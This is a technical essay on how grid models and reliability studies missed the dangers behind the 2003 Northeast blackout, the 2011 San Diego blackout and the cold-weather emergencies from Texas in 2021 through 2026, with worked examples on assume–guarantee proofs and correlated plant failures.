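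A line's rating limits how hot the conductor gets, and therefore how far it sags, but the rating is safe only if the space below is clear. Where the Harding–Chamberlin line failed, the conductor hung about 14 meters above the ground, and investigators found the remains of a tree nearly 13 meters tall with its top missing. That afternoon, the line could safely carry less than half of its rating. FirstEnergy's ratings also assumed a cooling wind of 1.9 meters per second, while the wind in parts of the Akron area had dropped below 0.6. The wind assumption mattered less, because Harding–Chamberlin was too lightly loaded to sag dangerously over clear ground, even in still air.

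NERC holds people responsible for all this, and writes that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose." But FirstEnergy could have followed ordinary practice and still had trees in the space it assumed was empty when it rated its lines, even though the trees look like a failure of compliance. It cleared its lines on a five-year cycle, which was common in the industry, and flew over them twice a year. NERC had no standard for the clearance between trees and lines. None of the three lines had suffered a lasting outage from a tree since at least the start of 2001, and when Hanna–Juniper failed, a crew was trimming trees three spans away.

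The model did not include the relays. A routine contingency study compares the flow on each line with its rating to find overloads, which operators then have some time to relieve. It does not normally simulate the relay that may disconnect the line in a second or two. As in Quebec, each relay worked as its engineers had intended. The Task Force estimated that, without these relay operations, the overloaded lines might have stayed up for another 15 minutes to an hour, long enough for people to recognize the emergency and act.

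### Was the grid secure at 15:05?

The Task Force concluded from simulations that the grid met the N-1 criterion at 15:05, just before the Harding–Chamberlin line failed. Investigators spent thousands of hours matching a model of the eastern grid, with more than 43,000 buses and 57,600 lines, to readings from over 1,500 places at that time. They then simulated more than 800 possible losses, including that of Harding–Chamberlin, and none pushed a line or a voltage outside its limits.

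The result depends on the voltage limits used. The investigators judged 95 percent of nominal voltage to be the lowest appropriate level for the 345-kilovolt network around Cleveland and Akron, but FirstEnergy accepted 90 percent. If the area had lost its Perry nuclear plant before 15:05, the voltage at one major substation could have collapsed on reaching 90.5 percent, which was still within FirstEnergy's limit. The area would have had room for only about 150 megawatts of additional demand, or 2 percent of its total. The Task Force called the system technically secure but "highly vulnerable."

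The simulations also assumed that Hanna–Juniper could carry its full rating, when contact with a tree would take it out of service at 88 percent or less. If the investigators had entered the limits that the trees actually imposed, some of the 800 cases might well have failed. Planners had also missed the danger. FirstEnergy had contributed to a regional study of multiple losses under the conditions expected in 2003, and none of the study's cases produced an overloaded 345-kilovolt line.

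If a verifier had turned the simulations into a proof at 15:05:00, it would have proved that this network could lose any one element on the list and keep every flow and voltage within limits. Harding–Chamberlin failed 41 seconds later and, as the proof would have guaranteed, no other line was overloaded. But the proof would not have covered a second loss, and losing either Hanna–Juniper or the Perry plant at that point would have pushed other lines past their emergency ratings.

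NERC's rules gave FirstEnergy the usual 30 minutes to make the grid secure again after losing a line, but a second line, Hanna–Juniper, failed after 26. FirstEnergy did not act in that time because it did not know it had lost the first line. Even an operator who secured the grid in 29 minutes would have been too late. The 30-minute limit allows the grid to remain exposed for a time after every loss, on the assumption that a second loss is unlikely to follow so soon. That afternoon was hot and still, and there were trees under several lines, so a second loss was much more likely than usual.

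By 16:05 the proof would have described a network that included three 345-kilovolt lines and twelve 138-kilovolt lines that were no longer in service. Its mathematics would have been correct but useless for deciding what to do. A new proof would have needed an accurate list of the lines in service, and the tools that should have supplied one had been out of order for much of the afternoon. If operators renew a guarantee every few minutes, the model error rate, ε, has to include the chance that the recorded state is wrong at each renewal. Even if the proof had correctly shown that the grid was insecure, someone would have had to act on it, and nobody ordered the load shedding that could have stopped the cascade.

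### New rules and recent failures

In 2003, NERC's standards were voluntary. The Task Force's first priority was to make them mandatory, with substantial penalties. Congress provided for this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first enforceable standards took effect in 2007.

Several standards directly address the failures of 2003. FAC-003 requires companies to keep vegetation a minimum distance from major transmission lines and to inspect the lines every year. PRC-023 covers relays that respond to an overload as if it were a fault. Its main criterion requires that a relay not trip at or below 150 percent of a line's highest seasonal four-hour rating when the voltage is 85 percent of normal. Sammis–Star tripped at about 120 percent of FirstEnergy's rating with the voltage near 91 percent, so a relay that met this criterion would probably have left it in service. East Lima–Fostoria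 Central tripped three minutes later at 80 percent voltage, and the criterion might not have prevented that.

Requirements to check the monitoring tools themselves took longer to introduce. Since 2018, the standard TOP-010 has required transmission operators to have a process that notifies them when their alarm processor fails. Another standard requires them to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes.

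Control rooms still lose their monitoring and control tools. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 such events in 2024, up from 33 in 2023, although the five-year trend is downward. ERCOT (2026) defines these events as losses of monitoring or control that impair real-time decisions for at least 30 minutes. In 27 of the 42 events, operators completely lost the ability to monitor or control their grids, but none of the 42 led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customers' supply. From 2020 to 2024 the average outage lasted 77 minutes, and NERC calculates that the systems were available 99.992 percent of the time, or all but about 42 minutes a year. That is a good record, but these averages do not show how long operators took to notice each failure, and much of the harm at FirstEnergy came from the delay in noticing.

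Some of the causes are ordinary. Operators sometimes run computers at another control center, and have lost both monitoring and control when a firewall misrouted traffic or the license for the connecting software expired. In another case, somebody replaced a failed clock and set up the time signal incorrectly. After one failure of communication between control centers, PJM (2025) listed robust "heartbeat" protocols among the lessons. A heartbeat is a signal that a system sends at regular intervals while it is working, so a missing signal reveals a failure. In June 2026, NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced another lesson, about a control system's switch to its backup.

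Losses of state estimation or contingency analysis rose from six in 2023 to ten in 2024. The main cause was errors in how the model represented another company's grid, the same problem that had stopped MISO's estimator at 14:40 on the day of the 2003 blackout. NERC says many companies have extended their models beyond their own territory to monitor events on neighboring grids, and that this has increased the risk of inaccurate data and wrong records of how the network is connected. A more complete model has more inputs that can become outdated. NERC advises companies to give their neighbors plenty of notice before adding or removing a substation, so that the neighbors can update their models in time.

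## The 2011 Arizona–Southern California blackout and the limits of each operator's view

On September 8, 2011, the loss of one transmission line in Arizona set off a blackout that reached San Diego and Baja California, Mexico, within eleven minutes. About 2.7 million customers, or at least five million people, lost power. In 2003, wrong data about a line outside MISO's area had disabled MISO's tools. The operators in 2011 knew even less about one another's grids, and FERC and NERC staff (2012) attributed much of the blackout to this lack of knowledge.

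### Eleven minutes

Power reached the area by three parallel routes. A chain of 500-kilovolt lines ran west from Arizona along the Mexican border, and five 230-kilovolt lines, together called Path 44, ran south from the San Onofre nuclear plant. The third route ran between them through the lower-voltage networks of the Imperial Irrigation District, a public utility in the California desert, and the Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency.

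That afternoon, a technician for the utility Arizona Public Service (APS) was isolating a capacitor bank on the Hassayampa–North Gila line, part of the border route. He wrote the time of step 6 in the space for step 8, so he resumed at step 9 and skipped the step that would have diverted the current around the bank. When he opened the next switch, an arc formed and grew until it connected two of the line's phases. Relays correctly disconnected the line, which was carrying 1,391 megawatts. The grid should have survived, as it had when the same line tripped on July 7.

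| Time | Event | Current on Path 44 afterwards (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | Hassayampa–North Gila line trips | 5,900 |
| 15:28:16 | Imperial's two Coachella Valley transformers trip | 6,600 |
| 15:32:10 | Imperial's Ramon transformer trips | About 7,200 |
| 15:35:40 to 15:37:41 | Transformers in and near Yuma, Arizona, trip | 7,800 |
| 15:37:55 | El Centro–Pilot Knob line trips | 8,400 |
| 15:37:58 | An automatic scheme trips generators in Mexico | 9,500 |
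| 15:38:02 | The same scheme trips the S Line, Imperial's link to San Diego's grid | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | Another scheme cuts Path 44 at San Onofre | 0 |

About 77 percent of the lost line's power moved to Path 44, and the other 23 percent moved through the two desert networks. The load on each Coachella Valley transformer jumped from 83 to 130 percent of its normal rating. Their relays were set to trip at 127 percent, and both transformers disconnected within 40 seconds. Each further loss added to the current on Path 44. The scheme at San Onofre was set to cut all five Path 44 lines if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps, and it cut them at 15:38:21.

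San Diego, Yuma and Baja California were now an island with too little generation. Relays shed up to 75 percent of San Diego's demand within 1.3 seconds. In Baja California, relays shed 512 megawatts of demand, but generators producing about 590 megawatts tripped, so the region drew more power from San Diego. The whole island was dark by 15:38:38. The blackout cut off 1.4 million customers of San Diego's utility (4,293 megawatts of demand), 1.1 million in Baja California (2,150 megawatts) and 146,000 in Imperial (929 megawatts). San Diego's utility took 12 hours to restore power to all its customers.

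Hardly anyone could see enough of this to act. Imperial had no live data showing that the Arizona line had failed. The California Independent System Operator (California ISO), which managed the grid around San Diego, could not see that Imperial's transformers had tripped. The federal agency's state estimator had stopped solving more than half an hour before the line failed, and the agency had told nobody. WECC, then the reliability coordinator for the western grid, saw both losses, but APS had promised to restore the line within minutes. This was impossible because the phase angles at the line's two ends had moved about 72 degrees apart, and a relay would block any reconnection above 60. APS had no instrument that could show the angle difference while the line was out of service.

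The California ISO believed it had 30 minutes to bring Path 44 back within its limit and called on generators that needed 10 or 20 minutes to start, but nobody was monitoring the 8,000-amp threshold.

### How a simplified neighbor misleads

A regional control center normally has live measurements only for its own grid, as *Distributed Contingency Analysis over Wide Area Network among Dispatch Centers* (2017) explains. When the center simulates outages, it replaces outside grids with a simplified equivalent. Imperial's software put an imaginary generator at the end of each line to a neighbor.

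Suppose a city imports 1,000 megawatts over three parallel paths. A large utility owns paths A and B, and a small one owns path C. Paths A, B and C carry 60, 30 and 10 megawatts for each degree of difference in phase angle between their ends. Together they carry 100 megawatts per degree, so the difference is 10 degrees and the flows are 600, 300 and 100 megawatts.

The small utility models everything outside its territory as a generator that feeds 100 megawatts into one end of path C and a customer that draws 100 megawatts from the other. The model calculates a flow of 100 megawatts on the path, which matches the meter readings.

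Then path A fails. Paths B and C together carry 40 megawatts per degree, so the angle must rise to 1,000 ÷ 40 = 25 degrees. Path B now carries 750 megawatts and path C carries 250. The small utility's model still shows 100 megawatts on path C, because the imaginary generator's output is fixed.

Engineers have better equivalents. *Feature- and Structure-Preserving Network Reduction for Large-Scale Transmission Grids* (2019) describes one that joins the points on the boundary with artificial lines. Here a single artificial line carrying 90 megawatts per degree could stand in for paths A and B. If path C consisted of two identical lines and one failed, this model would correctly put about 53 megawatts on the other. But when path A fails, the small utility should lower the artificial line from 90 megawatts per degree to 30, and it can do so only if somebody tells it about the failure. To study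 the failure in advance, the utility would need to know what the artificial line replaced.

### What the studies left out

Reliability standards covered the "bulk electric system," which usually meant equipment at 100 kilovolts or above. The Coachella Valley transformers connected 230 kilovolts to 92, so they fell outside that definition, and the other operators mostly ignored them. Yet about 12 percent of the power from the failed line, or 168 megawatts, crossed Imperial's 92-kilovolt network. The California ISO told investigators that it lacked the information to study such equipment outside its own territory. A draft study for CFE, the Mexican utility, had already suggested in January 2011 that outages on the high-voltage lines could push harmful flows through Imperial's network, and Imperial had received a copy.

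Imperial's next-day study also assumed that more power plants were running than actually were. It represented the grid outside Imperial's area with a standard model of a peak summer day, when nearly every plant runs. By September, maintenance had begun, and the model included over 1,000 megawatts more generation than the area actually had. More than 600 megawatts of the difference came from plants in Mexico whose outage the California ISO had posted on its public website. The model showed 1,118 megawatts flowing on the Arizona line, about 20 percent less than the line actually carried, and the study did not show that losing the line would trip Imperial's transformers. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2014), Imperial's longer-term studies did not consider the loss of that line at all. APS did no next-day studies and relied on seasonal studies and a manual.

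Even a model of the whole grid depends on the data that individual operators report. WECC had such a model, which included both the transformers and the outage in Mexico, but its next-day study missed the danger because the forecasts of power transfers between operators were inaccurate. When WECC reran the study with the actual transfers, it showed the transformers overloading past their trip point. The transformers also had twice the impedance in WECC's planning model that they had in its real-time model, which changed their calculated load by about 16 percent.

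WECC's study also left out the two automatic schemes that operated in the last half minute. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2015) records that both fell outside WECC's definition of the schemes it had to study. Southern California Edison, which owned the San Onofre scheme, had classified it as a "safety net" for extreme events and never studied its effects on the grid.

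The scheme on the S Line was meant to protect a transformer at El Centro that was carrying only 38 percent of its normal rating when the scheme operated. The scheme first tripped 432 megawatts of generation in Mexico that was also supporting San Diego. In the investigators' simulation, tripping only the line would have left Path 44 at about 7,730 amps, below the San Onofre threshold, and San Diego would probably have kept its power. Both schemes operated as their owners had set them, but neither owner had studied how they would work together.

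The investigators could closely reproduce the event up to the separation at San Onofre, but the standard western models gave the wrong outcome after that point. In a simulation by San Diego's utility, load shedding prevented a blackout in the area cut off by the separation. The investigators' simulation showed a collapse only after they added details from the event itself, including the generators that had tripped.

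Two minutes before the Arizona line failed, it was at 78 percent of its official limit and Path 44 was at 59 percent. WECC held that operators who stayed within conditions they had studied could not, in normal operation, be near a limit that would cause a cascade if exceeded. This informal guarantee depended on the models used in those studies, and the studies had left out that afternoon's conditions.

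### Local proofs and joint assumptions

A proof about a grid with dozens of owners would probably have to be compositional, combining separate proofs for each part. One method is assume–guarantee reasoning, which involves proving that each part behaves acceptably as long as its neighbors meet stated assumptions. Together, these proofs cover the whole grid only if someone also shows, without circular reasoning, that the neighbors' guarantees imply those assumptions.

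In the three-path example, suppose path B can safely carry 900 megawatts and a relay disconnects path C at 200. The large utility proves that it can lose path A as long as path C stays in service, because path B would then carry only 750 megawatts. The small utility proves that path C is safe as long as its neighbors send no more than 150 megawatts through it. Both proofs are correct, but losing path A violates both assumptions. Path C then has to carry 250 megawatts, so the relay disconnects it. This leaves path B carrying all 1,000 megawatts, so it trips too and the city loses power.

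A full assume–guarantee proof would have exposed the conflict, since the large utility could not have shown that it would never send more than 150 megawatts through path C. This is an advantage over the practice of 2011, when four regional groups carried out the West's seasonal studies and compared results informally, relying on experience and judgment. The Arizona line belonged to one group and Imperial to another.

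The check still covers only what the neighbors write into their assumptions. If they exchange guarantees about power flows but omit the 8,000-amp trigger at San Onofre, the proof can succeed without covering the event that blacked out San Diego. The assumptions also change whenever a neighbor takes a plant out for maintenance.

Small chances of error add up across many boundaries. The western grid had 53 transmission operators. If each one's assumptions about its neighbors have at most a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, the guaranteed minimum chance that all of them hold is 1 − 53 × 0.01, or 47 percent. The real figure could be much higher, particularly if the same events cause several assumptions to fail together, but the local proofs cannot establish that.

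Imperial could have allowed for what it didn't know by assuming larger flows from outside, which would have been a conservative overapproximation. The investigators calculated that generating 600 megawatts more near the Imperial Valley substation, and 600 less in Arizona, would have kept the transformers at about 111 percent of their normal rating after the line failed, well below the trip point. Shifting generation this way would have cost money on every similar day.

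Unlike in the example, Imperial's own grid was also not secure. Forty-four minutes before the Arizona line failed, Imperial's software calculated that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would load the other to 139 percent and trip it. The software had no audible alarm, and the operator did not have the right display open. Imperial might not have acted on the warning anyway, because it planned to respond to such a loss by starting generators afterwards, which took about ten minutes. This part of the failure came from how people used the model, and better data about neighboring grids would not have fixed it.

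### Sharing data after 2011

FERC and NERC made 27 recommendations. They asked operators to conduct and share next-day studies, to update their models with neighbors' outages and planned transfers, and to include any low-voltage equipment that could affect the wider grid. WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response* lists 51 activities with completion dates from 2011 to 2015. WECC broadened its definition of automatic schemes within a month of the blackout, and the California ISO began receiving live data on the Coachella Valley transformers.

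In 2014, FERC gave final approval for a separate company, Peak Reliability, to take over the coordinator's job from WECC. By then WECC no longer held that there were no limits of the dangerous kind in normal operation, and FERC reports that WECC had recognized several. In May 2015, FERC announced the last of six settlements over the blackout. It included a $16 million penalty for WECC, $13 million of which was for reliability improvements (FERC, 2015).

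Data sharing was slow to arrange, partly because information about power plants is commercially sensitive. WECC drafted a common nondisclosure agreement, but fewer than 30 of about 100 organizations had signed it when the investigators were finishing their report. In January 2012, NERC proposed a definition of the bulk electric system that specifically included transformers with at least two terminals at 100 kilovolts or more. The Coachella Valley transformers had one side at 92 kilovolts and did not meet that test, so someone would still have had to notice their importance and add them.

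The gap has narrowed since then but has not closed, and errors in modeling neighboring grids were still disabling control-room tools in 2024.

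## Texas in February 2021 and planning scenarios that excluded the storm

Operators in the Southwest lacked a good model of neighboring grids in 2011, while the part missing from the Texas model in 2021 was in another industry, natural gas. A winter storm that February froze power plants and gas wells at the same time, and ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of the state, ordered load shedding for nearly three days. The cuts reached 20,000 megawatts, the most that American grid operators have ever deliberately imposed. On the first night, the grid came within minutes of a complete blackout.

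Estimates of the harm vary widely. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021) reports that more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power and at least 210 people died, most of them because of the outages. UT Austin Energy Institute's *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* gives an early count of at least 57 deaths and reports that 4.5 million homes, rather than people, lost power. Click2Houston's *Timeline* (2022) gives a later count of 246 deaths, but that includes car accidents, some of which would have happened without the outages. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the Texas economy lost $80 billion to $130 billion, while the Energy Institute puts property damage alone at more than $195 billion.

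### A forecast with 1,352 megawatts to spare

ERCOT publishes an assessment before each season of whether it will have enough generation. In September 2020 it said these assessments studied "a range of normal to extreme scenarios," according to San Marcos Corridor News' *ERCOT Analyzes Electric Supply For Upcoming Fall And Winter Seasons* (2020). The final winter assessment, published on November 5, showed nearly 83 gigawatts of capacity for an expected peak demand of 57.7 gigawatts, according to S&P Global's *ERCOT expects sufficient resources for the coming winter and spring* (2020).

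Demand had an even chance of exceeding the expected peak. ERCOT also calculated an extreme peak of 67,208 megawatts, which demand had a 10 percent chance of exceeding. For outages, it assumed 8,616 megawatts in a typical case, based on weekday mornings in the previous three winters. Its extreme case was 13,953 megawatts, which it placed at the 95th percentile. The worst scenario in the assessment combined extreme demand with extreme outages:

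82,513 − 67,208 − 13,953 = 1,352 megawatts.

This was below the 2,300 megawatts at which ERCOT expected to declare an emergency, so the assessment did contain a warning. But even in this scenario, the grid had enough power for every customer.

| | Worst scenario (MW) | February 2021 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 67,208 | 76,819 (estimate without cuts) |
| Capacity out of service | 13,953 | 34,000 (average over 54 hours) |
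| Result | 1,352 to spare | 20,000 of demand cut off |

Demand exceeded the scenario by about 9,600 megawatts and outages exceeded it by about 20,000, so supply accounted for roughly two-thirds of the error. The comparison is a little unfair to ERCOT, because the 34,000 megawatts of actual outages include wind turbines and the scenario's outages did not. ERCOT had considered low wind in a separate scenario that removed 5,279 megawatts, but it did not combine low wind with extreme demand and extreme outages. FERC and NERC point out that the combination would have shown a deficit of 3,927 megawatts. ERCOT would then have forecast blackouts, though less than a fifth as large as the cuts it eventually ordered.

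ERCOT based both of its demand forecasts on the same record of past winters, most of which were mild. The record therefore contained little evidence of how steeply demand climbs in severe cold, when backup electric heaters switch on. The outage forecast was also too low. Even its extreme case for 2021 allowed for less than the 14,702 megawatts of unplanned outages on ERCOT's grid during a cold spell in February 2011.

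The scenarios also described a single peak, but the storm lasted for days. ERCOT's grid can handle extreme demand only for fairly short periods, according to Rice University's *February freeze analyzed one year later* (2022). Utilities normally rotate outages so that nobody is without power for long, but Texas utilities must reserve at least 25 percent of demand for automatic load shedding and also spare critical customers such as hospitals. When they had to cut up to 28 percent of peak demand, they had few other circuits to rotate, and some people had no power for four days.

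NERC's national assessment for the same winter reported that ERCOT anticipated no reliability issues. The method included an entry for gas-fired plants that might lose their fuel at an extreme peak, but the accuracy of the assessment was limited by the accuracy of the number entered.

### Frozen plants and frozen wells

Between February 8 and 20, 1,045 generating units in Texas and nearby states had 4,124 outages, partial losses of output or failed starts. Of these units, 58 percent were gas-fired and 27 percent were wind farms, and the rest included coal, solar and nuclear units. FERC and NERC attribute 44.2 percent of the failures to freezing and 31.4 percent to fuel problems, most of which involved gas. Another 21.1 percent were mechanical or electrical, and these also became more common as the temperature fell. On ERCOT's grid, freezing accounted for about 48 percent of failures.

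Ice disabled power plants by affecting individual components. Many southern power plants stand in the open so that they don't overheat in summer. Their instruments measure pressure and water levels through sensing lines, which are tubes filled with water. At one Texas coal unit, the water in these lines froze, the instruments falsely showed too much water in the steam drum, and the unit shut down while producing 577 megawatts. Ice on wind turbine blades unbalanced them or made them less efficient. FERC and NERC estimate that protecting turbine blades, sensing lines and the instruments attached to those lines could have reduced the affected capacity in Texas by 67 percent.

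Gas wells are vulnerable to cold because they bring up water with the gas, and the water can freeze in the wellhead equipment and stop production. Some companies shut their wells early to prevent damage, and icy roads kept trucks from collecting the water from other wells. At its lowest, Texas gas production was 70.1 percent below the January average, compared with a drop of 22 percent in the cold spell of 2011.

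### How cutting power reduced the gas supply

A gas-fired plant usually burns gas as it arrives by pipeline, and many of the wells and processing plants that supply the pipeline run on electricity. When ERCOT orders load shedding, it specifies how much load to cut, and local utilities choose which circuits to disconnect. Most of the gas facilities surveyed by investigators were not on the utilities' lists of critical customers. The state's application form for critical status excluded "field services," which may have discouraged gas producers from applying. Utilities therefore cut power to some of the facilities that supplied gas to the plants ERCOT was trying to keep running.

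Suppose frozen plants leave a grid short by 10,000 megawatts, and every 1,000 megawatts of cuts disables gas facilities that fuel 200 megawatts of generation. The first 10,000 megawatts of cuts cost another 2,000 megawatts of generation. Cutting a further 2,000 megawatts of demand costs another 400, and so on. The total is

10,000 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + …) = 10,000 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 12,500 megawatts.

If every 1,000 megawatts of cuts disabled 500 megawatts of generation, closing the gap would take a total of 20,000 megawatts of cuts. If every 1,000 megawatts of cuts disabled 1,000 megawatts of generation, load shedding could never close it.

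A model of the electric system alone gives 10,000 in every case because it treats the fuel supply as a fixed input. Imperial's model of its neighbors had the same defect in 2011. A conservative overapproximation of the fuel supply would allow for the shortage, but it couldn't show operators that their own power cuts were making it worse, or which circuits to leave connected. To show either, the model would have to include the gas facilities and the circuits that serve them.

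The feedback loop between load shedding and gas supply made the shortage worse but did not start it. Among gas-fired units that had trouble getting fuel, 60 percent had already had an outage, a partial loss or a failed start by February 14, before ERCOT ordered any load shedding. FERC (2021) attributes 21.5 percent of the fall in gas production to loss of power, though the full report also gives 23.5 percent. Some gas facilities lost power because the storm brought down lines, and investigators could not separate them from those that utilities had disconnected. Weather and freezing directly caused 58 percent of the fall in production. At gas processing plants, the share of losses due to power failures rose from 15 percent on February 14 to 21 percent on February 17, which is consistent with a real but fairly modest effect from load shedding.

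In June 2021, Texas enacted a law that requires officials to map the state's electricity supply chain, including gas facilities, and update the map every year. A gas facility can now qualify as critical only if it is prepared to operate in severe weather. Without this requirement, utilities might keep supplying power to a well that has already frozen.

### Half the plants at once

EPRI (2021), a research institute for the electricity industry, reported that half of ERCOT's supply capacity was unavailable during the storm. It listed "common-mode failures across systems," also called common-cause failures, among the reasons. A simple calculation shows how badly assuming independent failures can underestimate the risk of such an event.

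Suppose a grid has 400 plants of equal size, and each has a 10 percent chance of being out of service at the winter peak. This is close to ERCOT's typical case, in which 8,616 of 82,513 megawatts were unavailable. If the failures are independent, the average number of plants out of service is 40, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6. The probability that at least 200 are out is

Σ C(400, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(400−k) ≈ 8 × 10^(−91),

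where the sum runs from k = 200 to 400 and C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose k plants from 400. In practice, a planner would treat such an event as impossible.

Now suppose that severe cold coincides with one winter peak in 50, and that each plant then has a 50 percent chance of failing. In other winters the chance is about 9.2 percent, which keeps the average at 10. Given severe cold, the probability that at least half the plants fail is about 52 percent. The overall probability is therefore

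0.02 × 0.52 ≈ 0.01,

or about once in a hundred winters. The contribution from ordinary winters is negligible.

Each plant has the same average reliability in both calculations, so a planner who knew only those averages could not tell which calculation was right. The planner would also need to see how the plants behave together in severe cold. If severe cold comes in one winter out of 50, there is a 94 percent chance that a three-winter record includes no severe cold (0.98³).

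Building more plants helps much less if they share the same weakness. NERC's assessment put ERCOT's reserve margin at 49.8 percent, or about 150 megawatts of capacity for every 100 of expected peak demand. If half of that capacity fails, only 75 megawatts remain for every 100 of expected demand, and severe cold pushes actual demand well above the expected level.

ERCOT's method was better than assuming that plants fail independently, because it used the historical range of total outages, which reflects at least some failures with a shared cause. But no event in that history was nearly as bad as the 2021 storm. If a verifier proved the example grid safe by assuming independence, the model error rate, ε, would have to include the 2 percent annual chance of severe cold.

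### Unforeseeable, ignored, underpaid or isolated

The scale of the disaster would have been hard to predict. Unplanned outages across the region were more than four times as large as in 2011, the previous worst event, and US gas production had its largest monthly fall on record. But ERCOT was expecting severe cold. Meteorologists had warned of it in early February, and ERCOT alerted power plants on February 8.

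Argonne National Laboratory's *Feb. 2021 Electricity Blackouts and Natural Gas Shortages in Texas* (2021) calls the event extremely similar to those of December 1989, February 2011 and January 2014. After the 2011 event, federal investigators identified frozen sensing lines, instruments, valves and turbine blades as common causes of failure and recommended protecting plants against the cold. They also named frozen wells, icy roads and rolling blackouts as the three main causes of lost gas production, so evidence that gas and electricity failures could worsen each other was available ten years before the 2021 storm.

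Few rules required anyone to act on this knowledge. More than 40 percent of the plant owners and operators that FERC and NERC questioned in Texas and the southern part of MISO's grid said they had not adopted specific recommendations from 2011 or from NERC's later guidance. In Texas, 26 generating units had no winter plan. Because the recommendations were voluntary, a model that assumed full compliance with the rules would still have overestimated the plants' performance.

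Market design helps explain why owners did so little. Generators in ERCOT's market earn money mainly by selling electricity, so an owner who protects a plant against severe cold recovers the cost only in the rare hours when the protection matters. Paying generators to have capacity available might help, but MISO already held a capacity auction, and freezing still caused 45 percent of outages in its southern region, nearly the same share as in Texas. The comparison is only suggestive because these are shares of all outages, not rates of failure. *What Happened in Texas?*, a collection of articles on the crisis, describes proposed market reforms as addressing pieces of "a highly complex failure across multiple infrastructure and regulatory systems."

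Critics of the state's isolation from other grids also have a point. ERCOT could import just over 1,000 megawatts, while MISO and its western neighbor, the Southwest Power Pool, together imported nearly 13,000 from areas farther east with milder weather. At their worst points, those two operators cut a combined 3,418 megawatts of demand, compared with ERCOT's 20,000. But Argonne National Laboratory notes that the grids next to ERCOT had no emergency power to spare, so larger connections would have helped only if they gave Texas access to power from farther away. Even 13,000 megawatts of imports would not have replaced all the power ERCOT had to cut.

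The ignored warnings explain more than the other three accounts, because earlier investigators had identified both the components that froze and the effect of blackouts on gas production. Better markets or grid connections could have reduced the damage, but neither would have corrected a forecast that allowed for fewer outages than Texas had already experienced.

### Assessments after the storm

ERCOT added more severe scenarios to its assessment for the summer of 2021, saying it wanted "to restore the trust" in its ability to assess risks (Utility Dive, 2021). But the highest demand it considered for the following winter was 72,772 megawatts, about 4,000 less than the estimated peak during the February storm (S&P Global, 2021).

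ERCOT's assessment for the winter of 2022–23 finally combined high demand, unexpected plant outages and low wind. MyRGV's *ERCOT says grid still vulnerable* (2022) reports that ERCOT calculated the grid could be short by 9,000 megawatts or more in that case.

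## Cold-weather grid emergencies from 2011 to 2026

In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott disabled more generation than the 2021 Texas storm had, mostly farther east. It was at least the fifth time since 2011 that cold had shut down enough power plants to endanger an American grid. Investigators had described the main causes after the 2011 event, so the later emergencies show how an industry responds after learning what its models and designs left out.

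### Comparing the events

| Date | Region | Unplanned generation lost (MW) | Load shed (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | Texas (ERCOT) | 14,702 | About 4,000 |
| January 2014 | Eastern US and Texas | About 19,500 | Under 300 |
| January 2018 | South-central US | About 15,000 | 0 |
| February 2021 (Uri) | Texas and south-central US | 61,305 | 23,418 |
| December 2022 (Elliott) | Part of the eastern grid | 90,500 | 5,400 |
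| January 2025 (four storms) | Texas and most of the eastern grid | 71,022 | 0 |
| January–February 2026 (Fern and Gianna) | Eastern two-thirds of the US | Comparable to January 2025 | 0 |

The figures for 2021, 2022 and 2025 come from FERC and NERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025). They are peak coincident outages, the most capacity out of service at any one moment, and exclude plants that had already broken down when the storms began. The 2014 figure covers only losses due to the cold.

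The two totals also cover different regions. The 90,500 megawatts of outages in Elliott were all on the eastern grid, while the 71,022 in January 2025 include Texas. On the eastern grid alone, outages in January 2025 peaked at 57,396 megawatts, 37 percent below the Elliott figure. In Texas they peaked at 13,990 megawatts, compared with 34,290 in February 2021.

Outage counts make January 2025 look worse than February 2021. FERC and NERC compare 4,445 outages in Texas in January 2025 with 4,124 in February 2021, but the 2021 count covers a larger area and 13 days instead of 22. One plant can also add several outages to the count if its output drops in steps. Peak megawatts lost is a better measure, because the need for load shedding depends on how much generation is missing at once.

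A zero in the last column means only that no grid operator ordered load shedding. NERC's president reports in *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026) that during Fern, ice and falling trees brought down local lines and about one million people lost power. Energy Central (2026), a trade website, reports at least 153 deaths, mostly from hypothermia.

### Twelve years of voluntary advice

The inquiry into the February 2011 blackouts recommended that plant owners insulate and heat exposed equipment, inspect it before each winter, and prepare for cold as seriously as for summer heat. The inquiry could not enforce this advice. NERC could have written an enforceable standard for FERC to approve, but it published a voluntary guideline instead. The inquiry into the January 2018 emergency recommended a mandatory standard, but none was in force when Winter Storms Uri and Elliott hit. According to Power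 Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri*, FERC approved the first version of EOP-012, the standard for preparing power plants for extreme cold, in February 2023, two months after Elliott and twelve years after the 2011 blackouts.

In December 2024, EPRI still listed sensing lines among the components most at risk and said that in many plants they lacked insulation, heating and enclosures. Protection for the gas supply also came slowly. In February 2024, FERC approved a rule requiring operators to give priority to critical gas facilities during load shedding, but freeze protection for the gas industry's own equipment remains voluntary in most of North America.

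The mandatory standard took three attempts. FERC found the first version unclear about which plants it covered and too open-ended about deadlines, and it ordered further changes to the second. The third, which took effect in October 2025, gives owners 24 months to fix existing freeze protection and 48 months to install new protection. An owner who discovered that month that a plant needed new protection could have until October 2029 to install it.

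### Winter Storm Elliott

Elliott was shorter than Uri, the 2021 storm, but the temperature dropped much faster. FERC and NERC calculated the largest drop within 12 hours at each weather station, and the average in the Southeast was 35°F (20°C), compared with 21°F (11°C) during Uri. In slides reproduced in *FERC-NERC-Regional Entity Joint Inquiry Into Winter Storm Elliott* (Heins, 2023), federal staff call the outages of December 23 and 24 unprecedented and note that they coincided with peak winter demand.

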